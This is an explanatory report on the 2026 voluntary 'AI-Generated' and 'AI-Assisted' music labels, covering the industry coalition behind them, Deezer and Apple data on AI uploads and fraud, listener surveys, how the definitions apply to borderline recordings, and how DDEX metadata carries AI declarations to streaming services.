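# The 2026 voluntary AI music labels: adoption and the limits of self-disclosure

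## What was announced in July 2026, and why did the record industry want AI labels?

On 10 July 2026, eight music organisations announced two voluntary labels for sound recordings, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", so that listeners on streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music can see whether generative AI was used to make a track. Generative AI in music means software such as Suno or Udio, which can turn a typed description into a finished song, and tools that produce only a voice or an instrument. Roughly, AI-Generated is for recordings whose creative content comes entirely or mostly from such software, and AI-Assisted is for recordings that people substantially made but that include some AI material.

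Five of the eight organisations represent record companies. IFPI, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, has more than 8,000 member companies worldwide, and the RIAA, the Recording Industry Association of America, has several hundred in the United States. A2IM represents over 600 independent American labels, IMPALA represents Europe's independent companies, and WIN, the Worldwide Independent Network, connects independents' trade associations internationally. The other three mainly represent performers and creators. The Grammys, the organisation behind the awards, has 30,000 songwriters, performers, producers and engineers as members. SAG-AFTRA is an American union of about 160,000 media workers, including recording artists. The Human Artistry Campaign is an alliance of more than 180 organisations that lobbies on AI and creative work.

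Under the plan in IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), the labels apply to individual tracks, not to albums or artists. The suggested icons are a black tile with "AI" in white capitals for AI-Generated and a white tile with a lowercase "ai" for AI-Assisted, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*. Metadata, the data that accompanies a recording, would support the icons. The organisations said they would work out the implementation with streaming services, distributors and standards bodies, and that the labels would be available "in the near future", but they gave no date. For now, the labels don't cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art, so a song whose words and tune came from a chatbot needs no label if people sang and played it.

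The chief executives of IFPI and the RIAA, Vikki Oakley and Mitch Glazier, said listeners want to know whether music was made with AI. The announcement also mentioned compliance with legal requirements that differ between countries. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Music Business Worldwide, Glazier said that artists who want to use AI should be free to do so, and that transparency is "the best way to have it both ways". Record companies have artists who use these tools, and a single AI label would have grouped their music with songs generated from prompts.

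Some supporters also saw labelling as one part of a larger argument about AI. In ARIA (2026), Annabelle Herd, who heads the Australian record industry's trade body, welcomed the labels but said copyright gives creators the consent and payment that a label cannot.

### Who stands between a musician and a listener

When an artist has a record company, the company typically pays for the recording, controls the rights and promotes it. A distributor then delivers the audio file to the streaming services with its metadata, such as the title, performers and credits. Each streaming service stores the track, decides what to display next to its title and whether to recommend it, and pays royalties back through the distributor. Some record companies do their own distribution. Anyone with an audio file, including a musician without a record company, can go to a distributor directly.

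The people who know for certain whether AI sang the lead vocal are therefore at the opposite end of this chain from the company that controls what listeners see. Apple, for example, sends its instructions about tagging AI content to record labels and distributors, as Complete Music Update (2026) reported, because they submit the tracks.

None of the eight organisations represents the streaming services. A trade body can recommend a label to its members and lobby for it elsewhere, but it cannot make Spotify or Apple Music display it. The services have their own association, DIMA, whose listed members are Amazon, Apple Music, Feed.fm, Pandora, Qobuz, Spotify, TIDAL and YouTube (DIMA, 2026). DIMA said it looked forward to more detailed and accurate AI metadata, but did not commit to displaying the labels. Three days after the launch, no major service had announced plans to adopt them, according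 to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026).

The coalition's eight organizations also have no power over someone who makes a thousand songs with Suno and uploads them through a distributor, because that person probably belongs to no record company or union.

### How much AI music arrives, and how much people play

The announcement cited two figures on the scale of the problem, one from Deezer, a French streaming service, and one from Apple Music. Since January 2025, Deezer has checked incoming tracks with its own software, which detects traces of AI generators in the audio. Deezer (2026) reported that in April 2026 it was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 44% of everything delivered. Earlier figures in the series are in Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* and Deezer (2025),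 and later ones are in Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a Deezer press release of 13 October.

| Date of Deezer's figure | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of deliveries | All other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
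| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | not calculable |

Deezer does not publish the numbers in the last column. They are calculated by dividing each count by its share, and they are approximate because the inputs are rounded. Deliveries of everything else barely changed in fifteen months, so nearly all the growth in what Deezer receives came from AI.

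Deezer says the AI share of daily uploads went over 50% at its peak in June and, in October, was still over 50% only on peak days. This is narrower than the July report in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time. If other deliveries have stayed near 95,000 a day, 90,000 AI tracks would be a little under half of an average day's uploads.

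Apple's numbers are less detailed. Oliver Schusser, an Apple Music vice president, said in an April 2026 interview that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" and that such music made up less than 0.5% of usage, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. In an open letter in May, Apple put AI music at "significantly less than 1%" of plays, 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’* reported. Apple had published no newer figures when it announced its own AI label in August, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*. On Deezer, the share of plays is higher and has grown, from about 0.5% in November 2025 to between 1% and 3% in both April and October 2026.

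AI tracks make up a third or a half of uploads but little of the listening, partly because the two percentages measure different things. Each delivered track counts once whether or not anybody plays it, and most of the AI tracks delivered to Deezer are never played. Listening is spread over decades of back catalogue and concentrated on well-known songs, so one day's uploads from unknown human musicians would also get a small share. People also tend to find music through artists they know, playlists and what others are talking about, and a mass-produced track from a made-up artist has none of these advantages.

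Deezer credits its policy of keeping detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. That may help, but Apple reports an even lower share and hasn't announced a similar exclusion, so the policy can't be the main explanation.

The larger reason was fraud. Streaming services generally pay royalties from a shared pool, divided according to plays. A fraudster uploads tracks, has bots play them, and collects royalties that would otherwise go to other musicians. Cheap songs in bulk suit this fraud because plays spread over thousands of tracks are harder to spot than a sudden hit by an unknown artist. Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it withholds royalties on the ones it catches. Apple says it excluded about 2 billion manipulated plays of all kinds that year. If Deezer's 85% still holds, people listening to AI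 music account for roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer, which is close to Schusser's figure.

Labels are useful only for the small part of AI music that is heard by people rather than bots. The industry can cite examples of such music. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* described Velvet Sundown, a fake band with AI-made songs and an invented biography that passed 1.4 million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025. It also described an argument in Australia over a charting cover of "Like a Prayer" with more than 35 million Spotify plays. Some experts suspected the cover was AI because the audio sounded unusually compressed, but nobody in the argument had a declaration to go by.

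The volume figures are also limited because Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks, and its tool does not typically flag a human recording with some AI in it. The July AI-Generated label is broader, since it also covers tracks with an AI lead vocal over human playing. Deezer's figures give no indication of how many tracks would be labelled AI-Assisted. Deezer's count, the best evidence for a labelling scheme that depends on declarations, came from detection software.

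### What listeners can hear, and what they want

The eight organisations said that fans want to know, but they cited no survey. Music Business Worldwide cited one in its report of the launch, a study of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. In two results that are now widely quoted, 97% of respondents could not tell AI songs from human ones, and 80% wanted fully AI-generated music clearly labelled.

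Ipsos ran the study online from 6 to 10 October 2025 with adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, using quotas to keep each national sample proportional. Participants first listened to three tracks, two of which were fully AI-generated, and decided whether each one was. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

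The 97% is the share of participants who failed the test, probably by not identifying all three tracks correctly, rather than the share of songs that people get wrong. If that was the standard, someone tossing a coin for each track would pass 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants passed. They may have done worse than chance because they took the polished AI songs for human, or an unfamiliar recording from 1970 for a fake, or because "don't know" answers counted as failures. Three clips in one genre are too few to show how often people mistake AI music in general, but they are enough to show that ordinary listeners can't reliably detect it by ear.

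The 80% figure may overstate support for labels. Participants took the listening test first, and 71% said the results surprised them, so they evidently learned how they had done. If the question about labels came after that, as the order of Deezer's account suggests, they answered it just after finding out that they couldn't tell AI music from human music. They also gave up nothing by saying they wanted labels. Deezer, the sponsor, wasn't neutral either. At the time it was the only streaming service that detected and tagged AI music for its users, and since January 2026 it has sold its detection technology to others.

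The result may still be right, and other research gives it some support. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported on a study by Luminate, an entertainment data company, in which net interest in AI use in music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. About a third of participants were indifferent. The study measured comfort with AI, not demand for labels, but it is consistent with a public that would like to be told when music uses AI.

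More awkwardly for the coalition, the 2025 question covered only fully AI-generated music, so the most quoted survey on the subject offered no evidence for or against the AI-Assisted label when the eight organisations proposed it. Four months later, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) presented a second round, again with 9,000 people in the same eight countries, in which 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. In France, slightly more people wanted labels on assisted tracks (90%) than on fully generated ones (88%). Respondents did distinguish between uses of AI. While 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, 45% found it acceptable for that artist to produce, mix or master with AI.

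Alongside the second survey, Deezer published a comparison between what listeners believe and what their libraries contain. Of the streaming users Ipsos asked, 74% thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. The two groups are different, and one track in a library of hundreds is not much. Still, a small amount of AI music seems to have reached a great many listeners who don't know they have it, which helps explain why the industry is concerned despite the tiny share of plays.

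### The "explicit" marker as a model

Supporters of the labels saw a precedent in the parental advisory sticker for explicit lyrics, which first appeared on records more than 35 years ago and survives on streaming services as a small "explicit" marker beside a track's title. The AI labels would appear in much the same place. Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, had argued for this a month before the launch, reasoning that Spotify and Apple already show one standard marker on the track itself and could as easily show another.

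Like the AI label, the explicit marker is voluntary in origin, begins with a judgement by whoever releases the recording, and reaches the listener only because the service chooses to show it. But a missing explicit marker is easier to notice. A parent who hears swearing on an unmarked track knows at once that the marker is missing and can complain, whereas a listener who hears an unmarked AI voice will most likely notice nothing, if the Ipsos test is any guide.

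## What do the two labels mean, and where is the line between them?

Whoever releases a track has to choose between AI-Generated, AI-Assisted and no label. The eight organisations defined the labels in about 70 words, which appear in full in IFPI's 10 July press release, *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI*.

A recording is AI-Generated if generative AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements of the recording". IFPI gives three examples, and any one of them is enough:

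- AI generated the lead vocal performance.
- AI generated a key instrumental performance.
- The music came entirely from prompts.

A recording is AI-Assisted if people "substantially" created it and it expresses human creativity, but generative AI supplied "some expressive elements". People must also have performed the lead vocal and primary instruments.

The examples make AI-Generated broader than its name suggests, and "primary portion" doesn't have to mean more than half of the work. A single AI lead vocal is enough, even if people wrote the song and played every instrument. IFPI described the labels as a way to tell "wholly AI recordings" from those in which artists used AI "in limited ways". A recording of a band playing live behind an AI singer fits neither description, but it would be labeled AI-Generated. Listeners who see the black "AI" tile therefore can't assume that no musicians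 were involved.

Both icons use the same two letters, so anyone who hasn't read the definitions has to guess that capitals mean more AI. The two also sound identical when spoken. Schmahl's *AI Labeling*, an article for the music equipment site Gearnews, reports a plan to put the icons on cover artwork, like the stickers for explicit lyrics, as well as in track lists.

### Why an AI-written song needs no label

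A recorded song is two works, the composition (the words and tune) and the recording, and they often have different owners. The July labels cover only the recording, and IFPI gave no reason for leaving out the composition.

Schmahl called the omission hard to justify in a scheme whose whole purpose is transparency. He also pointed out that the excluded fields have their own trade organisations, which the announcement didn't mention. That may largely explain the omission, since none of the eight organisations mainly represents songwriters or music publishers.

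Steve Canfield, a former professional composer, offered another explanation in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). He argued that software can find traces of an AI generator in a performance, but no test can tell a model's chord progression or second verse from a person's, so the industry standardised the part it could check. This explains at most half of the scheme. An AI-Assisted label is also hard to check, because Deezer's tool is designed to detect fully AI-generated tracks. The July labels depend on declarations anyway, as does the tag for AI-written compositions that Apple Music introduced in March.

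Songwriters face a different rule when they register their work. ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which collect royalties for songwriters in the United States and Canada, accept partly AI songs but have told writers not to register fully AI ones, according to Canfield. The labeling and registration rules can therefore give opposite results for the same music. A choir's recording of a song written entirely by a chatbot needs no label, but nobody should register the song. If a songwriter has a synthetic voice sing her own song, she can register it as usual, but the recording counts as AI-Generated.

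People accused of releasing AI music already point to the songwriting in their defence. In January 2026 IFPI Sweden barred "Jag vet, du är inte min", by an AI artist called Jacub, from the national chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The team behind it replied that human songwriters and producers had guided the creative process. Canfield took the case as a sign that chart compilers will have to judge songwriting claims they can't verify. Under the July labels this defence would make no difference, because a recording with an AI lead vocal is AI-Generated whoever wrote the song.

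### Borderline recordings

IFPI calls its definitions "high-level guidelines", and neither IFPI nor the RIAA seems to have followed them with a FAQ or a revision. The fullest later guidance is a FAQ with examples that ARIA (2026) published in August, when it announced that it would use the July definitions to decide which recordings could enter the Australian charts. The FAQ concerns chart eligibility, so it doesn't bind anyone choosing a label for a streaming service, but in it ARIA answers several questions that the July wording leaves open.

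| Recording | July wording | ARIA's chart FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the song; people sing and play it | No label | Not mentioned |
| People wrote the song; AI sings the lead | AI-Generated | AI-Generated |
| AI converts a human lead vocal into another voice | Unclear | AI-Assisted |
| Human lead vocal with AI backing vocals | AI-Assisted | AI-Assisted |
| Electronic track with no performed instrument and some AI sounds | Unclear | Depends on the sounds |
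| AI mastering | Probably no label | Negligible |
| AI noise removal | Probably no label | Not mentioned |

The Australian cover of "Like a Prayer" is a real example of the second row. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the cover reached fourth place on two ARIA charts in July. Josh Fawaz, the Queensland man behind it, then confirmed that he had used AI and updated its Spotify description to list the vocals and drums as AI-generated. People wrote the song decades ago, but the AI vocal alone makes this recording AI-Generated.

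Voice conversion is harder to classify. A person sings, and software replaces the sound of the voice but keeps the melody, timing and phrasing. A human performed the lead vocal, as the AI-Assisted definition requires, but a model generated the vocal that listeners hear, which is IFPI's first example of AI-Generated. ARIA puts AI that materially changes a human performance under AI-Assisted, and its example is a translation made with a voice-to-voice tool. That seems right for a singer who wants to release the same song in Spanish. It seems less suitable when a producer sings a guide vocal and turns it into an imitation of a star, but that recording would also get the milder label because the process is the same.

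SAG-AFTRA, one of the eight organisations, already defines a "Digital Voice Replica" in its *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, an appendix to its code for sound recordings. The term means a recognisable clone of a particular artist's voice, built only from that artist's recordings, that stands in for the artist's performance. The July definitions have no equivalent term, and they don't distinguish between clones made with and without the artist's consent.

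The labels' wording is hard to apply to electronic music. A producer may enter notes on a screen and assign them to synthesizers, with nobody singing or playing. Without generative AI, the track needs no label. If the producer adds one AI-generated background sound, AI has not made the primary portion, but no human "performed" the primary instruments in the ordinary sense. Programming can sensibly be read as performing, which would make the track AI-Assisted, but IFPI hasn't confirmed this.

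ARIA would ignore the background sound if it were a short sample. AI drum machines and AI-made instrument sounds that a person then plays also count as negligible. Exempting drum machines is odd, because the drums may well be the key instrumental performance in dance music, and the same FAQ makes a track ineligible if that performance is AI-generated. ARIA doesn't explain how to tell a drum machine from an AI drummer, so the AI drums on a track like Fawaz's, but with a human singer, could either count as negligible or make the track ineligible.

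Mastering (the final adjustment of a recording's loudness and tone) and noise removal probably need no label because they add no expressive element. This is an inference, since IFPI mentions neither. ARIA exempts mastering and stem separation, which splits a finished mix into voice and instruments, on the principle that people wouldn't normally disclose such work if they had used other automatic tools. MusicHub, a distributor, lists noise reduction, restoration and pitch correction among "nongenerative technical processes". Restoration could still be hard to classify if the software fills a damaged passage with newly generated sound.

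### The words that nobody has defined

ARIA settled some of these cases by adding to the July wording. Its definitions page repeats the original text, in which people create an AI-Assisted recording "substantially". In the FAQ, they must create it "almost entirely", with AI used "in a minor way". Suppose people sing the lead and play guitar, bass and drums, and AI supplies the strings, brass and choir that fill half of the mix. That recording is probably AI-Assisted under the July wording. Under the FAQ it has no category, because it is hard to call almost entirely human but isn't obviously AI-Generated either.

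Without this guidance, someone choosing a July label has to decide alone what "key", "primary", "substantially" and "expressive" mean. If AI plays the saxophone solo on an otherwise human pop song, the solo may be the part everyone remembers, which would make it a key instrumental performance. But people played the guitar, bass and drums, which are presumably the primary instruments, so the recording seems to meet both definitions. A duet between a human singer and an AI singer has the same problem, since both sing lead.

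Two honest people could label the same track differently and both defend their choice, because the labels depend on the words "substantially" and "expressive". "Substantially" has no unit of measurement, so one musician might count the minutes of music that people performed, and another the instruments they played or the hours they spent. "Expressive" determines whether a recording with a little AI in it needs a label. Some would call reverb expressive because it changes the mood of a voice, but ARIA treats AI reverb as negligible if an ordinary plug-in could have done the job. The July definition sets no minimum, so a one-second AI sound effect could make a recording AI-Assisted.

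The eight organisations named nobody to settle such disagreements, but ARIA has a procedure for its charts. It assesses each recording on its own facts, invites the rights holder to submit evidence, and allows an appeal to a committee and then to its board. It expects judging recordings "to get harder before it gets easier". ARIA won't publish a list of the recordings it has assessed or excluded, so musicians elsewhere can't use its decisions to work out where the line is. Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music at RMIT University, told Information Age that it might be quite difficult to show that a song had passed some threshold of AI input.

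The vague wording already has consequences for the charts. On 30 July, less than three weeks after the labels appeared, IFPI (2026) announced principles that allow a recording made with generative AI into an official chart only if it is "substantially human made", which is also undefined. The principles also require rights holders to signal the AI use to consumers in line with the law, industry labelling standards or both. The day before, when record companies proposed these principles, Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) noted that such a requirement would make the AI labels "somewhat less voluntary" for anyone hoping to chart.

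Australia's chart code now uses the July wording. The code (ARIA, 2026) excludes music if AI generated "the entirety or the primary portion" of its creative elements, and ARIA can withdraw gold and platinum accreditations from titles it finds ineligible. The code refers to the creative elements of a "Title or Product", whereas IFPI refers to those of the recording, and the code has no exception for songwriting. This difference may matter because an AI-written song that people perform needs no July label, but someone could still challenge its place on the chart. In June, ARIA had chosen different wording for its awards, under which AI "cannot be the sole or central element" of a recording, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*.

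### Two labels or a longer list

The heads of IFPI and the RIAA defended the two labels as "immediately understandable" and "easily scalable". Both are reasonable aims. People glance at a track's title for a second or two, and few would read a list of the software used to make it. Thousands of companies also have to supply the information, in many languages, and they can build a choice between two labels into their systems more easily than a questionnaire about every vocal and instrument.

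Critics of simple labels object that they put very different uses of AI together. In Venable's *We Need a Taxonomy* (2026), the American law firm compared "AI music" with "the cloud" in the early days of cloud computing, when people used one term for several technologies and misunderstood each other until experts classified them. Venable called a choice between "AI" and "Not AI" too crude for music, because AI may have contributed to any of its layers, from the lyrics to the mastering. It wanted disclosures to describe how AI was involved, and it proposed five categories of tool:

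- assistive tools, which support a human process such as editing or mixing
- generative tools, which create new material, from a drum fill to a complete track
- substitution tools, which replace an existing market function, such as background library music
- simulation tools, which imitate identifiable voices, styles or performers
- infrastructure tools, which detect, label, license or pay for music

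Venable's objection was not specifically to the July labels, and AI-Assisted partly addresses it by providing a middle option. Venable's own categories would make poor labels for tracks. Venable concedes that they overlap. Whether a track is a substitute also depends on the market it competes in, and infrastructure tools may create no music at all. The simulation category is more useful because many listeners would presumably want to know that a voice imitates a real singer, which neither July label indicates.

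A list of the parts that AI made would be more practical. BVMI, the German record industry's trade body, supports the two labels for listeners, but under the rules that BVMI (2026) published on 30 July, companies that want a place on the German charts must also disclose how AI contributed to the composition, production, voice or sound design, and who had creative responsibility. Apple Music's tags and the categories of DDEX, which sets the industry's metadata formats, are also more detailed than the July labels.

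Such a list would remove some of the difficult judgements. A producer who ticks "drums" doesn't have to decide whether the drums are key to the track, although a singer with a converted voice would still have to decide whether to tick "vocals". Listeners would also learn more. Fawaz's note on Spotify identified the vocals and drums, whereas the AI-Generated label would have put his cover in the same category as a song that someone made from one sentence. The form would be longer, though, and more people would fill it in wrongly or leave it blank.

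The coalition's leaders expect to offer fans "additional information" as labelling spreads and the technology changes, and Helen Smith of IMPALA called the labels "an important initial step" towards a system for tracing where music comes from. They didn't say what they would add or when. Starting with two categories could make it harder to add detail later. A streaming service can reduce a detailed declaration to one of two icons once somebody has set the rule, but it can't recover the details from the icon, so distributors and record companies would have to ask artists about each track again.

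## How was a label meant to travel from the studio to the listener's screen?

The July announcement left the delivery method almost entirely open. IFPI mentioned "metadata and related delivery systems" but named no file format. DIMA, the streaming services' association, replied the same day that AI information "flows best when it travels the entire path from creator to fan". DIMA named one standards body, DDEX.

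DDEX (Digital Data Exchange) dates from 2006. Its most important metadata format for the labels is Electronic Release Notification (ERN), a message in which a record company or distributor describes a release to a streaming service and states the terms on which the service may offer it. In April 2025, more than a year before the July labels, DDEX told the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, that it had updated some of its standards to indicate whether AI had generated all, part or none of a piece of music. The coalition could therefore build on existing standards.

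In a hypothetical example, a singer records "Harbour Lights" with her own lead vocal and guitar and two friends on bass and drums, and her producer adds a backing choir made with generative AI. The correct July label is AI-Assisted, because people performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. Listeners will see that label only if the information about the choir is passed on at every step between the producer's computer and their phones.

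### From the studio to the distributor's form

The producer knows about the choir, but the singer may not if she had gone home by then, and the mastering engineer receives only a finished mix. In its map of the industry, DDEX (2023) splits studio work into tracking (recording the parts), mixing and mastering, and different people often do these jobs in different places. A bass player who worked from home could have made the part with an AI tool and told nobody. No one person has all this information unless somebody collects it during the work.

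Weeks or months later, someone fills in the distributor's form. It could be the singer, her manager, or a record company employee who has never met the producer. They may guess the answer, or skip the question if it's optional.

Even a correct answer can lose detail when the distributor's software converts it into DDEX's terms. The *XML reference*, a technical guide from the distributor LabelGrid, lists one AI question about the recording and another about the composition, each with four possible answers. DDEX's ERN format has only three values, so two of the four answers are converted to the same value.

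| Value in the ERN message | Answers on LabelGrid's form that lead to it |
|---|---|
| None | The producer used no generative AI |
| Partly | AI gave only minor help, or AI made material parts |
| All | Everything came from AI |

"Harbour Lights" and a song with an AI lead singer and a human backing band both become Partly in the main AI field. That field loses the distinction between "minor" and "material" before the track leaves the distributor, although the distinction would have helped anyone choosing between the July labels.

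LabelGrid then combines the answers about recording and composition by sending the higher one. If a human choir sings a song written entirely by a chatbot, the track is marked All, the same as a song generated entirely by Suno. The choir's recording needs no label under the July definitions. For albums, LabelGrid uses the highest value among the tracks and the cover art. An album of ten human recordings with an AI-generated cover is therefore marked All, though the July labels exclude cover art. A streaming service could avoid this album-level mistake by reading each track's value, but it can't separate recording from composition if it receives only the combined value.

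### What the delivery message can contain

An ERN message is a structured text file. It lists the people and companies involved, describes the release and each of its audio files and images, and sets out the deals that allow a service to offer the release.

ERN had no AI fields when DDEX (2022) published version 4.3 on 1 December 2022. The next revision, 4.3.1, added them. According to the release notes in DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite*, senders could then indicate that a generative AI tool had made a recording, or one contribution to it, "fully or in part". *Spotify moves to tackle AI abuse with transparency measures* (2025), an AFP report in The Standard, dates the option to the beginning of 2025. Version 4.3.2 corrected an unrelated field and did not change the AI fields.

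LabelGrid's guide documents three fields:

- ContainsAI gives the amount of generative AI in a recording, an image or a whole release, as None, Partly or All.
- AiContribution gives the same three values for one person's credited contribution.
- SpecialContributor has a single possible value, GenerativeAI, which replaces the person's name if AI did the whole of a credited job.

Each contributor also has a role. By attaching the AI fields to roles, a sender can report an AI vocalist, an AI-made instrumental part or AI mixing without writing any description. Leaving out the other players, and with the computer code removed, the record for "Harbour Lights" might look like this:

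```
Track:            Harbour Lights
Parental warning: NotExplicit
ContainsAI:       Partly

Contributor 1:    (the singer's name)
  Role:           Vocalist
  AiContribution: None

Contributor 2:    (the producer's name)
  Role:           StudioProducer
  AiContribution: None

Contributor 3:    GenerativeAI
  Role:           Vocalist
  AiContribution: All
```

ContainsAI comes directly after the parental warning, the field behind the "explicit" marker that supporters of the labels took as their model. The record is much more informative than "Partly" alone because it connects the AI to singing. But it lists two vocalists without showing which one sings lead, which the sender could fix by using a more specific role. The record also has no place for the AI tool's name, at least in LabelGrid's version, where the GenerativeAI entry replaces the reference to a named party.

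A computer can check labels for some contradictions. Sound Credit, which makes software for studio credits, says DDEX's rules allow a recording marked All to list only AI contributors, and bar one marked None from listing any contributor as Partly or All. These rules would not catch a false declaration that is consistent, such as None in every field for a fully AI-generated song. Merging recording and composition, as LabelGrid does, could also create a contradiction, because the choir's recording would be marked All while crediting human singers.

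DDEX's format lets companies declare AI use but doesn't require them to, and AFP described the system as voluntary in September 2025. However, a contract or law can require sender and recipient to use a technically optional field, which DDEX's *4.1 Terms and definitions* calls "contractually mandatory". A streaming service could therefore require an AI declaration with every delivery without DDEX changing its standard. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports that Apple made its own AI tags compulsory in August 2026 for content with a material AI-made portion.

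### What the streaming service does with it

A service can display a declaration only if it can read the version of ERN that contains it, and many companies have been slow to update. ERN 3.8, which has no AI fields, was still the most used version in May 2024, according to DDEX's slide presentation *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite (ERN)* (2024). DDEX had stopped supporting all versions of ERN 3 in 2022. Some companies were adding their own extensions to ERN 3 to do what ERN 4 already did.

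That figure is more than two years old and the situation has probably improved, but old versions remain in use. YouTube lists support for versions 3.4 to 3.8 and 4.3, all of which predate the AI fields. The versions are not interchangeable, so a distributor with a complete and honest declaration for "Harbour Lights" has no standard place to put it in a version 4.3 message. YouTube could collect the information another way, but the distributor would then have to build and maintain a separate connection just for YouTube.

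Even if the message arrives in a version with AI fields, the service may discard the AI data. The general rules for ERN releases, in DDEX's *7.1 General*, allow senders to include fields that a given type of release doesn't require, but the service may discard them "at its own discretion". A distributor can't tell from a successful delivery whether the service has kept the AI data or will show it to listeners.

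How to display a label is another separate decision. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* reported that Spotify's AI credits appear in the song credits on its mobile app and depend on a declaration through the record company or distributor. They identify AI in elements such as vocals or lyrics. The choir on "Harbour Lights" could be listed there under vocals, but a listener would have to open the credits to see it, whereas the July icon is meant to appear beside the title.

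A service also has to decide how to treat an empty field, which in DDEX's format means that nobody has stated whether generative AI was used. The value None means that nobody used it. According to *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse* (Anthony, 2026), when Apple introduced its tags in March 2026, it assumed that a missing tag meant no AI. The July labels have no icon for None, so listeners would see the same blank space in both cases even if a service stored the difference.

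### Turning a DDEX record into a July label

DDEX doesn't seem to have added a field to ERN with the values "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", which would be the simplest solution. In late November 2026, *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite (ERN)* still listed 4.3.2 as the newest version. This isn't conclusive, because DDEX can add permitted values without issuing a new version. DDEX's *Current allowed value sets*, dated 22 December 2025, has no values for the July labels, but it predates them by more than six months. As far as can be established, DDEX has announced no addition since.

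Further changes are likely. DDEX says that its present fields signal the amount of AI "at, for now, a very simple level", and that its AI working group is discussing how to extend them so that the information eventually reaches consumers. Houghton (2026) reports in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* that the major and independent record companies that backed common chart rules in late July also wanted industry-wide standards for AI metadata.

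Until DDEX adds such values, a streaming service that wants to show the July labels has to work them out from the existing fields. The coalition hasn't published a rule for doing so. The table applies the July definitions to the records a service might receive.

| DDEX record for a track | July label | What the service can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| ContainsAI is All | AI-Generated | Whether the sender included the composition |
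| Partly, and the only vocalist is AI | AI-Generated | Little |
| Partly, with one human and one AI vocalist | Either | Who sings lead |
| Partly, with an AI-made instrumental part | Either | Whether that part is "key" or "primary" |
| Partly, with the human singer's own credit also Partly | Either | What AI did to the voice |
| Partly, with AI only in mixing or mastering | Probably no label | Whether AI added anything "expressive" |
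| Partly, with AI only in the songwriting | No label | Little |
| Partly, with no details of contributors | Either, or no label | Almost everything |
| None | No label | Whether the sender was right |
| No AI value | No label | Whether anyone used AI |

Nearly all the trouble comes from Partly, which can correspond to either AI-Generated or AI-Assisted. The July AI-Generated label covers a human band with an AI lead singer, even though that recording is only partly AI. A service that matched All with AI-Generated and Partly with AI-Assisted would give that recording the milder label. If the service instead applied AI-Generated to every recording with an AI vocalist, "Harbour Lights" would get the wrong label because of its choir.

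The contributor fields reduce the problem but can't remove it. A role identifies a job, but the July definitions depend on how important that job was to the recording. An AI drum part may be central to a dance track and barely audible in a ballad, yet the entries would be identical. Voice conversion is also difficult to label because LabelGrid never gives a named person a value above Partly. A singer whose whole performance was converted into someone else's voice could have the same entry as a singer with one AI-repaired line.

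Credits can also make a track look more human than it is. Sound Credit's software calculates the value for a recording from its list of contributors, giving All if every contributor is AI and Partly if the list includes both people and AI. If someone types one sentence into Suno and adds their own name as producer, the software gives Partly, though IFPI lists a recording that came entirely from a prompt as an example of AI-Generated.

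Converting in the opposite direction fails too. AI-Assisted corresponds to Partly, but AI-Generated could be either Partly or All, and neither label identifies the contributors. A distributor that asked only for a July label couldn't fill in the DDEX fields or Spotify's credits.

The better solution is to ask for both. Whoever fills in the form can find out far more easily than a streaming service can whether the AI choir sings lead, and the answer could travel in its own field next to the existing ones. The form would be slightly longer, and DDEX would have to agree on the field. If each service writes its own conversion rule instead, "Harbour Lights" could be labelled AI-Assisted on one app and AI-Generated on another. *The Infrastructure Challenge* (Venable, 2026) warned that one disclosure could mean different things on different platforms.

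### Recordings that are already on the services

Adding a new field doesn't label tracks that distributors delivered before the field existed. If "Harbour Lights" had come out in 2024, its record would probably contain no AI value until somebody sent an update. The July announcement didn't mention recordings already in the services' catalogues.

DDEX's 2024 presentation calls ERN messages "statements of truth", which means that each new message gives the complete current description of a release. ERN "does not support updates to individual fields", so to add an AI label for the choir on one track of a ten-track album, the distributor has to resend the titles, artists, credits and deals for the whole album. A mistake anywhere in the new message could replace correct information.

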